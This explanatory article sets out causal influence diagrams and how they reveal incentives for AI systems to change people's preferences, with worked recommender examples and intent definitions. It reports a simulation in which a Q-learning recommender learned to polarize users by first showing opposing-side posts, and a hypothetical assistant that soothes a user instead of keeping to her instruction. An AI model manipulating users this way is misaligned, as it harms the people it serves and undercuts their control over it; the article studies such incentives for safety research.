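# Causal influence diagrams and the incentive of AI systems to manipulate people

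## How a causal influence diagram represents an AI system and a person

A causal influence diagram is a graph of a decision problem. It has a node for each decision an AI system makes, each quantity the system maximizes, and each other relevant variable, with arrows from causes to effects. AI safety researchers use these diagrams to work out which parts of the world a system would gain by influencing, without having to know how the system works inside. Those parts may include a person's opinions, tastes, moods and ratings, which can all be nodes.

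People are relevant because many AI systems learn from human reactions. A recommender system, the software that picks the next post or video in a feed, commonly counts a click as a success. It can get more clicks by learning what a user likes or by making the user easier to please. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of a recommender that optimizes for immediate enjoyment, serves more and more short, high-stimulation content, and over time may shorten its users' attention spans. Nobody has settled how often deployed systems change users in this way. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) treats it as a hypothesis that social media algorithms manipulate users' emotions to get more likes. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes a simulation by Evans and colleagues in which a learning algorithm did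 come to polarize simulated users early on, so that later recommendations catering to the polarization would succeed more consistently.

Rewarding the system for leaving people with good preferences would require someone to specify which preferences are good, a task that Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) call unenviable in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. For political views, there may be no defensible ranking.

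Asking the user does not settle the question either. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical user, Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging does. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling fine about it. She now endorses what the assistant did, though she might have been horrified by it when she gave the instruction.

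Researchers can use a causal influence diagram to ask whether the assistant's score depends on its changing Alice's preferences, without deciding which preferences she ought to have. They call such a dependence an instrumental control incentive.

### Nodes and arrows

*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an everyday example that has all the parts of a causal influence diagram. A lecturer, who is the decision-maker or *agent*, must choose whether to put a lecture online and cares about how well the students do in the test. The choice is a *decision node*, which researchers draw as a square. Test performance is a *utility node*, drawn as a diamond, where "utility" means only the number that the agent maximizes. Attendance is neither, so it is a *chance node*, drawn as a circle (some papers say "structure node"). Arrows run from the decision to attendance,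 from attendance to test performance, and from the decision straight to test performance, since a student may learn something from the recording.

An arrow from X to Y means that intervening to change X can change Y, and not the other way round. This is a stronger claim than correlation. For example, wet ground is evidence of rain, but wetting the ground doesn't cause rain. The graph must also have no cycles, meaning that no chain of arrows can lead back to where it began. Anything that changes over time therefore needs a separate node for each moment.

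Arrows into a decision node, unlike other arrows, are *information links*. They are usually dotted and show what the agent can take into account when it chooses. Carey and colleagues illustrate this by extending the lecture example. The number of graduate students in the class affects attendance, and the lecturer knows this number, so it has an information link to the decision. Student illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer cannot know about it in advance, so it has an arrow to attendance and no link to the decision. The lecturer also knows the reviews of a recent paper, so these have a link even though they have no bearing on the test.

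An arrow in a causal influence diagram means that one variable may directly affect another, although the relationship between them may ignore that input. Leaving out an arrow assumes that there is no direct effect, and much of what researchers prove with these diagrams depends on such assumptions.

### From a graph to a model

The graph shows what can affect what, but not by how much. To supply the quantities, Carey and colleagues define a *structural causal influence model*, a tuple $\mathcal{M} = \langle \mathcal{G}, \mathcal{E}, F, P \rangle$ with these components:

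- $\mathcal{G}$ is a causal influence diagram whose variables each take finitely many values, with real numbers for the utilities.
- $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of *exogenous variables*, one per node, standing for every influence on that node that the diagram leaves out.
- $F$ is a set of *structural functions*. Each one computes the value of a node from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and its exogenous variable. Decision nodes have no function yet.
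- $P$ is a probability distribution over the exogenous variables, which are independent of one another.

All the chance in the model sits in $\mathcal{E}$. Fix those values and the decision, and the rest follows by calculation.

To put made-up numbers on the lecturer example, let $D = 1$ if the lecture goes online and $D = 0$ if it does not. The share of students who turn up is $A = 0.9 - 0.5D - \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 in weeks when a cold is going round and 0 in other weeks, and the two kinds of week are equally likely. The average test score is $U = 50 + 40A + 10D$, so attendance adds up to 40 points and having the recording adds 10.

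A *policy* is the missing function for the decision node. It maps what the agent observes to a choice, and it has its own exogenous variable so that the agent can randomize. An *optimal policy* maximizes expected total utility, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\mathcal{U}]$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is the sum of all the utility nodes. This lecturer observes nothing useful. Staying offline gives an average attendance of 0.85 and an expected score of 84, while going online gives 0.35 and 74, so the optimal policy is to stay offline.

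An *intervention*, written $do(X = x)$, replaces the function for $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The university performs $do(A = 1)$ if it locks the doors with every student inside. Colds and recordings then no longer affect attendance, and the offline score rises to 90. The *potential response* $W_x$ is the value that a variable $W$ would take under $do(X = x)$. The exogenous variables keep their values, so if a cold was going round in the actual week, it is still going round in the hypothetical one.

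The last piece of notation is the one that matters most for manipulation. Suppose someone wants to know how much the online option costs the students purely because they stop coming. The plain comparison, 84 against 74, will not do, because the 74 includes the benefit of the recording. The *nested potential response* $U_{A_1}$ separates the two effects, and it takes two passes to compute:

1. Set $D = 1$ and note the attendance that results, $A_1$. In the example it is 0.4 or 0.3, depending on the cold.
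2. Put the decision back to what the policy chose, $D = 0$. Force attendance to the value from the first pass, and read off the score.

The answer averages 64. Staying away loses 20 points and the recording adds 10, which explains the overall loss of 10. No single decision by the lecturer could produce the situation that $U_{A_1}$ describes, in which the lecture is not online but the students stay at home as if it were. The situation is still well defined once the functions are specified. In general, $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$ is the utility that would result if only $X$ had responded to decision $d$ and everything else had responded to the actual decision.

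### Where the formalism comes from

Causal influence diagrams combine two sets of ideas that are older than their use in AI safety. Ronald Howard and James Matheson developed influence diagrams, with their decision and utility nodes, to help people make better decisions. The arrows in those diagrams did not have to be causal. Structural functions and the *do* operation came from Judea Pearl's work on causality.

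Researchers disagreed about how to combine influence diagrams with causal models. David Heckerman and Ross Shachter objected in 1995 that the meaning of an intervention is sometimes unclear, as with an intervention on someone's sex, and proposed to define causality in terms of explicit decisions instead. In 2002, Philip Dawid described something very close to the structural causal influence model, under the name "functional influence diagram". He also objected that deterministic functions require a modeller to specify relationships that the modeller may know nothing about, and that the choice can change the answer to a counterfactual question. This objection still applies when the variable is a person's state of mind.

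The version in use today dates from 2019, when Everitt, Ortega and colleagues required every arrow to be causal in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. They used the diagram to predict what a system trained on some objective will do, rather than to help someone make a decision. Carey and colleagues added the structural functions a year later, and Everitt, Carey and colleagues combined the two lines of work in *Agent Incentives* (2021). A separate branch deals with several agents at once. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) traces it from Daphne Koller and Brian Milch's multi-agent influence diagrams to structural causal games.

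Causal influence diagrams are still in use. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses them to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), agents built on language models draw a causal influence diagram of their task before acting and revise it as they go.

### Reinforcement learning as a diagram

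Unlike the lecturer, who decides once, most of the systems that worry people act many times and learn from the results. They usually do this by *reinforcement learning*, in which a system takes actions, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. The standard mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*. At each time step $t$, the environment is in some state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state might be the position of the dirt and the furniture. The next state follows with probability $T(S_{t+1} \mid S_t, A_t)$, and each state yields a reward $R_t$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

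Here are three steps of such a process. Round brackets mark chance nodes, square brackets mark decisions, and angle brackets mark utilities. The dotted lines are information links.

```
 <R1>          <R2>          <R3>
   ^             ^             ^
   |             |             |
 (S1) -------> (S2) -------> (S3)
   :          ^  :          ^
   :         /   :         /
   v        /    v        /
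 [A1] -----'   [A2] -----'
```

The first action can affect the second and third rewards, but not the first. Each action depends only on the current state, which is enough if the agent knows how the environment behaves and what it rewards. If the agent does not know these things, the modeller adds a hidden node for them, with arrows into the states or rewards they govern and no information link to the actions. Past states, actions and rewards are then evidence about the hidden node, so they need information links to later actions.

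The definitions in *Agent Incentives* cover a single decision, so a process with several decisions, like this one, must first be reduced to one. Everitt, Fox and colleagues describe two ways to do this in *Incentives from a causal perspective*. The first is to hold the policy fixed at every decision but one, which assumes that later behaviour would not adapt to a change in the situation, though it often would. The second is to treat the choice of a whole policy as one decision, but then the diagram no longer shows which of the original decisions an incentive belongs to.

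The diamonds are also somewhat fictional, because a system may receive no reward after its training ends. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) accept this in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, but argue that the system still acts as if it were maximizing the reward from its training, so the diagram can still predict its behaviour. The accuracy of the prediction depends on how well the training worked.

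### Drawing the person

A causal influence diagram can represent a person in several ways, and the choice determines which kinds of influence the analysis can detect.

In *reward modelling*, a system learns what to aim for from human feedback, such as ratings or comparisons. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues represent this by adding a hidden node for the person's preferences and a feedback node at each step to the Markov decision process. The feedback depends on those preferences and on everything that has happened so far. Each reward depends on the current state and all the earlier feedback, so a causal path runs from an action, through the feedback it prompts, to later rewards.

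*Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* describes a similar setup, in which the system watches a human act in a shared environment and infers what the human wants. In the diagram of this setup, arrows run directly from the human's preferences to the rewards, which the system never sees, whereas in reward modelling the preferences affect the reward only through what the person says about them.

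In both diagrams, the person's preferences are a single node with no arrows into it, so they stay the same at every step and the system cannot affect them. A modeller who draws a person this way assumes that preferences cannot change. Carroll and colleagues drop this assumption. They give the person a cognitive state at each time step, which covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what happens, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The next cognitive state depends on the current one and on the system's action. A diagram of this model has a new node for the person at every step, with arrows into it from the previous cognitive state and the previous action.

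The smallest diagram that includes a person whom the AI system can influence has three nodes and the same structure as the lecture example. In *Agent Incentives*, a recommender chooses which posts to show ($D$), the posts affect the user's opinion ($O$), and the posts and the opinion both affect the number of clicks ($U$). The nested potential response $U_{O_d}$ is the number of clicks that the recommender's usual posts would get if some other post $d$ had shaped the user's opinion.

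## A content recommender and the incentive to change its user's opinions

Real recommenders know something about a user before they choose what to show. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt and colleagues therefore draw a recommender with two extra nodes, one for the opinions the user started with and one for the system's model of those opinions:

```
 (original opinions) -----> (influenced opinions) -----.
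          |                        ^                   |
          v                        |                   v
 (model of opinions) .....> [posts to show] ------> <clicks>
```

The direct arrow from posts to clicks covers posts that suit the user as she already is, while the path through her influenced opinions covers posts that change her. As an example of the second kind, Everitt and colleagues give posts that stir up strong emotions, since it may be easier to predict what an emotional user will click on. The designers want the system to fit its posts to the user's interests, not to polarize her so that she becomes predictable, but the system's objective counts clicks gained either way equally.

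### The definition

An *instrumental control incentive* on a variable is present when the system's decision makes a difference to its utility by way of that variable. The control is "instrumental" because it is a means to utility. Carey and colleagues gave the most complete statement in 2020, under the shorter name "control incentive". A structural causal influence model with a single decision $D$ has this incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi^*$ meets the following condition. In at least one decision context $z$ that has a positive probability, some alternative decision $d$ makes these two expectations differ:

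$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid z] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\mathcal{U} \mid z].$$

The right-hand side is the utility the system expects when it follows its policy. The left-hand side is the utility it would expect if only $X$ responded to $d$.

In a small example with made-up numbers, a recommender shows a user two items and counts her clicks. It chooses only the first item, which is either "varied" or "narrowing", and a fixed rule picks the second. A varied item gets a click with probability 0.6 and leaves the user with broad tastes. A narrowing item gets a click with probability 0.5 and leaves her with narrow tastes. She then clicks the second item with probability 0.6 if her tastes are broad and 0.8 if they are narrow.

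| First item | User's tastes | First click | Second click | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | Broad | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Narrowing | Narrow | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Narrowing | Broad, as after a varied item | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The optimal policy is to show the narrowing item. The last row is the nested potential response $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, where $X$ is the user's tastes and $d$ is the varied item. Because 1.1 differs from 1.3, the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the user's tastes. The change in her tastes adds 0.2 clicks, and without it the narrowing item would be the worse choice.

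### What each part of the definition does

The inequality must hold under *every* optimal policy, which matters when several policies tie for best. Suppose the recommender could also show a two-part film that averages 1.3 clicks whatever the user's tastes are. It could then reach the maximum regardless of her tastes, so by the definition it would have no incentive to control them. But it could still show the narrowing item, which does equally well.

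The *decision context* is whatever the system observes before it chooses, such as its model of the user's opinions. A single context is enough for the incentive to exist, so a recommender that would gain by changing the opinions of one user in a thousand has the incentive, even if it gains nothing by changing the others'. The context must have positive probability because an optimal policy can prescribe anything for a situation that never arises. The 2021 definition by Everitt and colleagues differs slightly in that it refers to an incentive *in* a particular context and leaves the words "for some alternative decision $d$" implicit.

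The *alternative decision* restricts the comparison to values of $X$ that the system could have brought about, which in the example are broad and narrow tastes. Users with some third kind of taste might click on everything, but that doesn't affect the incentive if no item could give this user that taste.

Finally, the two sides only have to be unequal, so a system can have an instrumental control incentive on a person's opinions and still do best by leaving them unchanged. Suppose a user with narrow tastes clicked on the second item with probability 0.65 instead of 0.8. The narrowing item would then average 1.15 clicks against 1.2 for the varied one, so the optimal policy would leave the user's tastes broad. But if the system showed the varied item and her tastes became narrow anyway, the average would be 1.25 instead of 1.2, so there is still an instrumental control incentive on her tastes.

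### Finding the incentive in the graph

A designer can tell whether the incentive is possible without knowing the click probabilities, because Everitt and colleagues prove that this depends only on the graph. A causal influence diagram with one decision *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$. "Admits" means that at least one model with that graph has the incentive.

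The recommender diagram has such a path from the posts through the influenced opinions to the clicks. The user's original opinions and the system's model of them are not on any such path, because no chain of arrows leads from the posts to them.

The proof has two halves. The first shows that the criterion is *sound*, meaning that where there is no path, there is no incentive:

1. If no directed path runs from $D$ through $X$ to a utility node, then either $D$ cannot affect $X$ or $X$ cannot affect utility.
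2. If $D$ cannot affect $X$, then $X_d = X$ for every decision $d$ and every setting of the exogenous variables. Giving $X$ the value it would have had under $d$ changes nothing.
3. If $X$ cannot affect utility, then it makes no difference what value $X$ takes.
4. Either way $\mathcal{U}_{X_d} = \mathcal{U}$, so the two expectations are equal under any policy.

The other half shows that the criterion is *complete*, meaning that wherever there is a path, some model with that graph has the incentive. Everitt and colleagues construct a model in which every variable can be 0 or 1, each variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. Utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy chooses 1 and gets 1. If $X$ is instead given the value it would have had under a decision of 0, which is 0, the rest of the path copies it. Utility falls to 0, so the two sides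 of the inequality differ and the incentive is present.

Completeness means that no test that uses only the graph can be better, but it doesn't make a path strong evidence of an incentive. In the two-click example, if users with broad and narrow tastes were equally likely to click on the second item, the incentive would vanish but the graph would stay the same. Carey (2024) points out in the doctoral thesis *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that nobody has yet established how often an incentive is present when the graph admits it. The graph also doesn't show how strong the incentive is.

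A designer who wants to be sure the incentive is absent therefore has to break the path. The designer can do little about how posts affect opinions, but can change what the system maximizes. For example, Everitt and colleagues consider rewarding the system for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original preferences, instead of for actual clicks.

### The older intervention incentive

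An earlier definition was about control that the system would like to have, whether or not it has any. In 2019, Everitt and colleagues defined an *intervention incentive* on $X$ as present when the system could get more utility if it were also free to choose how $X$ responds to its causes:

$$\max_{\pi,\, g^X} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{g^X}] > \max_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}].$$

Here $g^X$ is a new structural function that replaces the original one for $X$. Decision analysts already called this a positive *value of control*. In the two-click example, free control over the user's tastes would let the recommender show the varied item to a user with narrow tastes. It would then average 1.4 clicks, which is more than 1.3, so there is an intervention incentive on her tastes.

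Under the graphical test, a diagram admits an intervention incentive on a node $X$ if a directed path runs from $X$ to a utility node after the analyst deletes any information links that an optimal policy can ignore. The path doesn't have to start at the decision, so the recommender diagram admits an intervention incentive on every node other than the decision, including the opinions the user held before the system showed her anything.

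Carey and colleagues replaced the notion of an intervention incentive because it can apply to outcomes that the system has no way to bring about. Their example is a chess program, which would always benefit if its opponent resigned at once. By the older definition, the program has an intervention incentive on the resignation even though it may have no move that would produce one, so the incentive doesn't help to predict how the program will play. The newer definition avoids this problem by using the potential response $X_d$, which only covers values of $X$ that some decision would produce.

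Everitt and colleagues had already conceded in their 2019 paper that, if the model is taken literally, a system can do nothing about a variable that its decisions don't affect. But they added that a model is often only an approximation. In the video game Super Mario, for example, the right sequence of moves can make the game run arbitrary code. A diagram of the game as its designers intended it would have no arrow for that. Unlike the newer notion, the older one can therefore still show where a missing arrow would be dangerous.

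A model can also have an instrumental control incentive on $X$ without an intervention incentive, so the newer notion is not simply a stricter version of the older one. The copying model from the completeness proof is an example. The system already gives $X$ its best possible value, so it would gain nothing from more control over $X$.

### Changes that earn the system nothing

A system can also change a person without gaining anything from the change. Suppose the narrowing item gets a click with probability 0.7, and every user clicks on the second item with probability 0.6. The recommender still does best by showing the narrowing item, which leads to an average of 1.3 clicks rather than 1.2, and the user still ends up with narrow tastes. But showing that item would average 1.3 clicks even if her tastes stayed broad. The recommender therefore has no instrumental control incentive on her tastes,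 and the narrowing is a side effect.

Carey defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. The analyst picks a baseline policy $\pi'$, a measure $\delta$ of how far apart two values of $X$ are, and a threshold $c > 0$. There is an impact incentive on $X$ if every optimal policy $\pi$ moves $X$ further than the threshold from its value under the baseline:

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta(X^{\pi}, X^{\pi'})] > c.$$

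If the baseline is "always show the varied item", the recommender in the modified example has an impact incentive on the user's tastes. A diagram admits an impact incentive on $X$ if the decision has a directed path to $X$ and a directed path, possibly a separate one, to some utility node. The path to utility is necessary because without it every policy, including the baseline, would be optimal, and the system would have no incentive to deviate from the baseline.

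Some researchers have proposed to limit side effects with an *impact measure*, which penalizes the system for moving a variable away from its baseline value. If the variable is the user's opinions, the penalty makes the system's score depend on them. The system then has an instrumental control incentive on the opinions, because it scores higher by keeping them close to the baseline. Carey thinks designers may want this in some cases, such as when politically motivated content creators are drawing users towards extremism and the recommender should counteract them.

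The line between an instrument and a side effect can also depend on what the modeller draws as the agent, even when the machine and any harm it does are the same. Carey credits Paul Christiano with an example that uses *Q-learning*, a form of reinforcement learning in which the system estimates how much reward each action will lead to and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the modeller treats the whole learner as an agent that maximizes reward, the diagram has a path from its action through the next state of the world to the reward. The next state becomes a side effect if the modeller instead treats only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, and the estimate as its utility.

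### Several decisions in a row

A feed makes many recommendations in a row, and the system's incentive for one recommendation can depend on how it makes the others. Suppose the system in the two-click example also chose the second item. Narrowing the user's tastes with the first item would then be useful only if the second item catered to narrow tastes.

Carey extends the definitions to this setting in a chapter with Langlois, van Merwijk, Legg and Everitt, titled *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*. The analyst again reduces the problem to one decision by holding the policy fixed at the others. Different policies may give different answers, so there are four versions of the incentive:

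- *A-optimal*: it is present under all optimal policies.
- *E-optimal*: it is present under at least one optimal policy.
- *A-pre-optimal*: it is present under all policies, good or bad.
- *E-pre-optimal*: it is present under at least one policy, good or bad.

The optimal versions are suited to a fully trained system, and the pre-optimal versions take in policies that a system might follow before then.

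Carey illustrates the difference with a combination lock that has two dials and opens at 9-9. The system sets one dial and then the other, and gets a utility of 1 if the lock opens. Every optimal policy sets the first dial to 9, and the position of the second dial then determines whether the lock opens. The incentive on the second dial is therefore A-optimal. But if the system has set the first dial to 8, the lock stays shut whatever it does next, so the incentive is not A-pre-optimal.

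An A-pre-optimal incentive is always A-optimal, an A-optimal one is always E-optimal, and an E-optimal one is always E-pre-optimal. Ruling out the E-pre-optimal version therefore rules out all four, and the original graphical test can do that. The analyst turns every decision except one into a chance node and looks for a directed path from the remaining decision through $X$ to a utility node. If there is no such path, no version of the incentive exists at that decision.

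### A simulated recommender that polarizes its users

The theorems do not show whether a learning system would find such an incentive and act on it. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021) tested this in a simulation. It uses the term *user tampering* for a recommender changing its users' preferences or opinions to get more engagement later.

Evans and Kasirzadeh start from a Markov decision process in which the state records how the user responded to recent recommendations. They argue that this state omits the user's preferences, which also affect what the user clicks on next. For example, two students might each have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one out of interest in politics and the other because his friends were in the pictures. The recommender's records of them are identical, but the first student is more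 likely to click on an article about national politics. Evans and Kasirzadeh therefore add a hidden node for the user's preferences at each step. Recommendations affect later preferences, and preferences affect later clicks, so there is a path from an action through the user's preferences to reward.

They argue that no practical redesign of the state would remove this path. A recommender can't plan ahead without a record of how its recent recommendations performed, and the user's preferences affect that record.

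Evans and Kasirzadeh distinguish the opportunity to tamper with a user's preferences from the act of tampering. User tampering is *learnable* if the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's preferences and some change to them would increase its expected reward. A system *exploits* user tampering if, in at least one state, it takes a different action from the one it would have learned to take if recommendations did not affect preferences.

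In the simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. Three click probabilities, one per source, represent the user. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4 for left-wing posts and 0.1 for each of the others, while a "centrist" starts at 0.4 for centrist posts and 0.2 for each of the others. There are also a "moderate left" user and two right-wing users who mirror the left-wing ones. Whenever a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, her probability of clicking on left-wing posts goes up by a random 1 to 10 percent, to a maximum of 0.75. Left-wing posts have the same effect on right-wing users' probability of clicking on right-wing posts, while the centrist's probabilities don't change.

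Evans and Kasirzadeh trained a Q-learner on these five users and then ran 10,000 evaluation episodes with each. With left-wing users, it settled on a policy with three phases:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the episode, it tried out centrist and left-wing posts, which showed what kind of user it had.
2. For roughly the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing posts, although these users seldom clicked on them.
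3. For the second half, it mostly showed left-wing posts to a user who had become more left-wing.

The recommender did the reverse with right-wing users. It could not polarize the centrist, and its recommendations to her followed her initial preferences. The same three phases appeared with four users who were not part of its training.

Polarizing the user gained the recommender little. Seven or eight right-wing posts raise the strong left user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts from 0.4 to about 0.6. Each of those posts gets about 0.3 fewer clicks than a left-wing post would have, and the change then adds about 0.2 clicks to each of the last 15 recommendations. By this rough arithmetic, the recommender gains less than one click per episode. Evans and Kasirzadeh also tried a crude policy that recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source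 had done best, and it got a similar total. Even so, the Q-learner arrived at the polarizing policy each time they retrained it.

This is good evidence that a learner can discover the path through a user's preferences from clicks alone, even if it doesn't represent those preferences. It is much weaker evidence about real feeds. Evans and Kasirzadeh built the polarizing effect into the simulation. They based it on research in which seeing the other side's views often made people more polarized, and they call their version a significant simplification. They also chose a basic form of Q-learning because it provably converges to the best policy. The deep-learning versions that large platforms would need have no such guarantee and might settle on a harmless policy that is nearly as good.

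### Teaching and persuasion

Evans and Kasirzadeh count any influence of this kind as tampering, whether or not it harms the user. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) object that this definition is too broad, since almost any AI system that interacts with people will influence them, and many are useful because they do. Their example is a system that uses reinforcement learning to put maths exercises in the best order. It has an incentive to change what students believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive.

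Suppose a tutoring system scores a point for each correct answer and chooses the first of two exercises. A pupil gets an easy exercise right with probability 0.6 and learns nothing from it. She gets a hard one right with probability 0.5 but learns a method that raises her chance on the next exercise from 0.6 to 0.8. Starting with the hard exercise earns 1.3 points on average, compared with 1.2 for the easy one. If the pupil learned nothing from the hard exercise, the average would be 1.1. The graph and the numbers are the same as the recommender's in the two-click example, so no test that uses only the graph and the utilities can distinguish the two systems.

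Honest persuasion has the same structure, since it also works by changing what someone believes. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person is aware of it and agrees to it, and coercion if she is aware of it but does not agree. Manipulation probably requires that she be unaware of the influence to some degree. A modeller could add a node for her awareness, but awareness would be hard to measure. Asking people whether a system has influenced them may prompt them to say yes, and even the designers may not understand what the system is doing.

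A system can also manipulate people without having the incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues point out that a language model trained to imitate internet text may pick up manipulative ways of talking from examples in that text. This can happen even if nothing in its training rewards it for influencing anyone. A system that does have the incentive may never act on it because it lacks the necessary data, training or ability.

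An instrumental control incentive on a person's beliefs is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation, so it can't serve as a definition, but it can still be a warning sign. Carroll and colleagues expect that a significant portion of the manipulation AI systems learn in practice will come from the incentives in their training, and that changing those incentives could prevent it. Designers can also look for the incentive before training a system if they know what the system will be able to affect and what it will be rewarded for. They usually can't tell whether a system is covert or harmful until they see what it does to people.

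This reply is weak because the warning applies to so many systems. If a person's reactions determine a system's reward and the system can affect her, the diagram will nearly always contain a path through her state of mind. Someone then has to judge whether the influence is welcome. This is easy to judge in the tutor's case, because the pupil came to learn maths, and harder for a recommender whose users never asked for narrower tastes.

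The criterion is more informative when designers use it to compare two versions of the same system. If one version's diagram has a path through the user's opinions and the other's does not, the version without that path cannot gain by changing those opinions, as long as its diagram is correct.

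## When influencing a person counts as intended

An instrumental control incentive depends on what a system can affect and what earns it a score, so having one does not establish whether the system changes people to raise its score. Carroll and colleagues note that a system may never act on an incentive it has. One version of the two-click recommender had the incentive but left the user's tastes broad. Another narrowed her tastes even though doing so did not raise its score.

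Criteria of intent are meant to identify cases where a system changes a person and that change is part of why the system acts. None of the criteria below requires the system to be conscious. They compare what the system did with what it would have done if the person had been going to change anyway.

### Would the system have done it anyway?

In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action not affected that outcome. They determine this from the agent's *epistemic state*, which consists of its utility function and the probabilities it assigns to different causal models of the world.

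Let $a$ be the action the agent takes and $REF(a)$ a set of alternatives to compare it with. The agent intends to affect a variable $X$ by doing $a$ if $X$ belongs to some set of variables $\mathbf{Y}$ that meets two conditions:

1. Some alternative $a'$ would be at least as good as $a$ if the variables in $\mathbf{Y}$ took the values that $a$ gives them:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a}[\mathcal{U}] \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} \mathbb{E}_{a'}[\mathcal{U}_{\mathbf{Y}_a}].$$

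2. No smaller set contained in $\mathbf{Y}$ meets condition 1. The empty set counts as a smaller set, so if an alternative was already as good, the agent intends nothing by its choice.

The right-hand side is a nested potential response. To test for intent, the analyst switches the system's decision to an alternative but gives the person's state the value it would have under the original decision. The definition of the control incentive swaps these roles, keeping the original decision and letting the person's state respond to the alternative.

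In the two-click example, the narrowing item averages 1.3 clicks and the varied item 1.2. If the varied item also left the user with narrow tastes, it would average 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4 clicks. The recommender would then have no reason to prefer the narrowing item, so narrowing her tastes counts as intended.

The definition refers to a set of variables because an agent can have several reasons for an action, each sufficient on its own. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a man called Louis who plants a bomb where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 units of utility to him. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He would have no reason to plant it only if both deaths were guaranteed without it. The smallest set that meets condition 1 therefore contains both deaths, so he intends both.

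A recommender can be in the same position. Suppose the narrowing item gets the first click with probability 0.7 instead of 0.5, and everything else stays the same. It now averages 1.5 clicks, while the varied item would average only 1.4 even if it narrowed the user's tastes. By the published definition, the recommender still intends the narrowing, because the varied item would also average 1.5 if it produced both the narrow tastes and the higher rate of first clicks, but not if it produced only one of them. The narrowing nevertheless looks like a side effect, because the recommender would show the same item even if both items narrowed the user's tastes.

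The incentive can be present without the intent only if the change works against the system's objective. Suppose the narrowing item gets the first click with probability 0.9, but a user with narrow tastes clicks on the second item with probability only 0.5. The table compares the three cases. "Fixed" means the variable takes the value the narrowing item would give it.

| Case | Narrowing item | Varied item | Varied, tastes fixed | Varied, first click fixed | Varied, both fixed | Intends to narrow tastes? |
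|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.5, then 0.8) | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 | Yes |
| Popular first item (0.7, then 0.8) | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.5 | Yes, together with the first click |
| Costly narrowing (0.9, then 0.5) | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 | No |

When narrowing the user's tastes lowers the average number of clicks, the first click alone explains why the system chooses the narrowing item. The system still has a control incentive, because that item would average 1.5 clicks instead of 1.4 if her tastes stayed broad.

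### Intent depends on how the modeller divides things up

In the popular-item case, the recommender intends the narrowing only if the first click is a variable in the model. A modeller could instead write the click's value directly into the utility of showing each item. The only variables left to fix would then be the user's tastes and the second click, neither of which is enough, so the recommender would no longer intend the narrowing.

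Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that intent depends on the model, and illustrate this with a version of the trolley problem. Someone pulls a lever that sends a runaway trolley onto a loop, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting the man and another for his death, the person who pulls the lever intends to hit him but not to kill him. If a single variable covers both, the person intends the man's death.

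A model of a user raises the same problem. Suppose a post makes her angry, and the anger both gets clicks and hardens her political views. If the diagram has separate nodes for anger and political views, the hardening counts as an unintended side effect. It counts as intended if the diagram combines the two into one node called "polarization", even though the recommender and the user are the same.

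Whether an effect counts as intended also depends on which alternatives the action is compared with. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe someone who takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is having no job, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her, but if it is another job at the same pay, he intends only to impress her. They suggest comparing an action with doing nothing, with what people would normally expect, or with what society considers right. For a recommender system, someone would have to decide what the normal feed is.

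### What the law counts as intent

Courts have long had to decide what people intended, and Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, bases a set of definitions on their practice. An agent *directly intends* a result if four conditions hold when it acts:

- It could have acted differently.
- It is capable of observing or inferring the result.
- By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
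- It aims at the result, or else some other available action was, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it.

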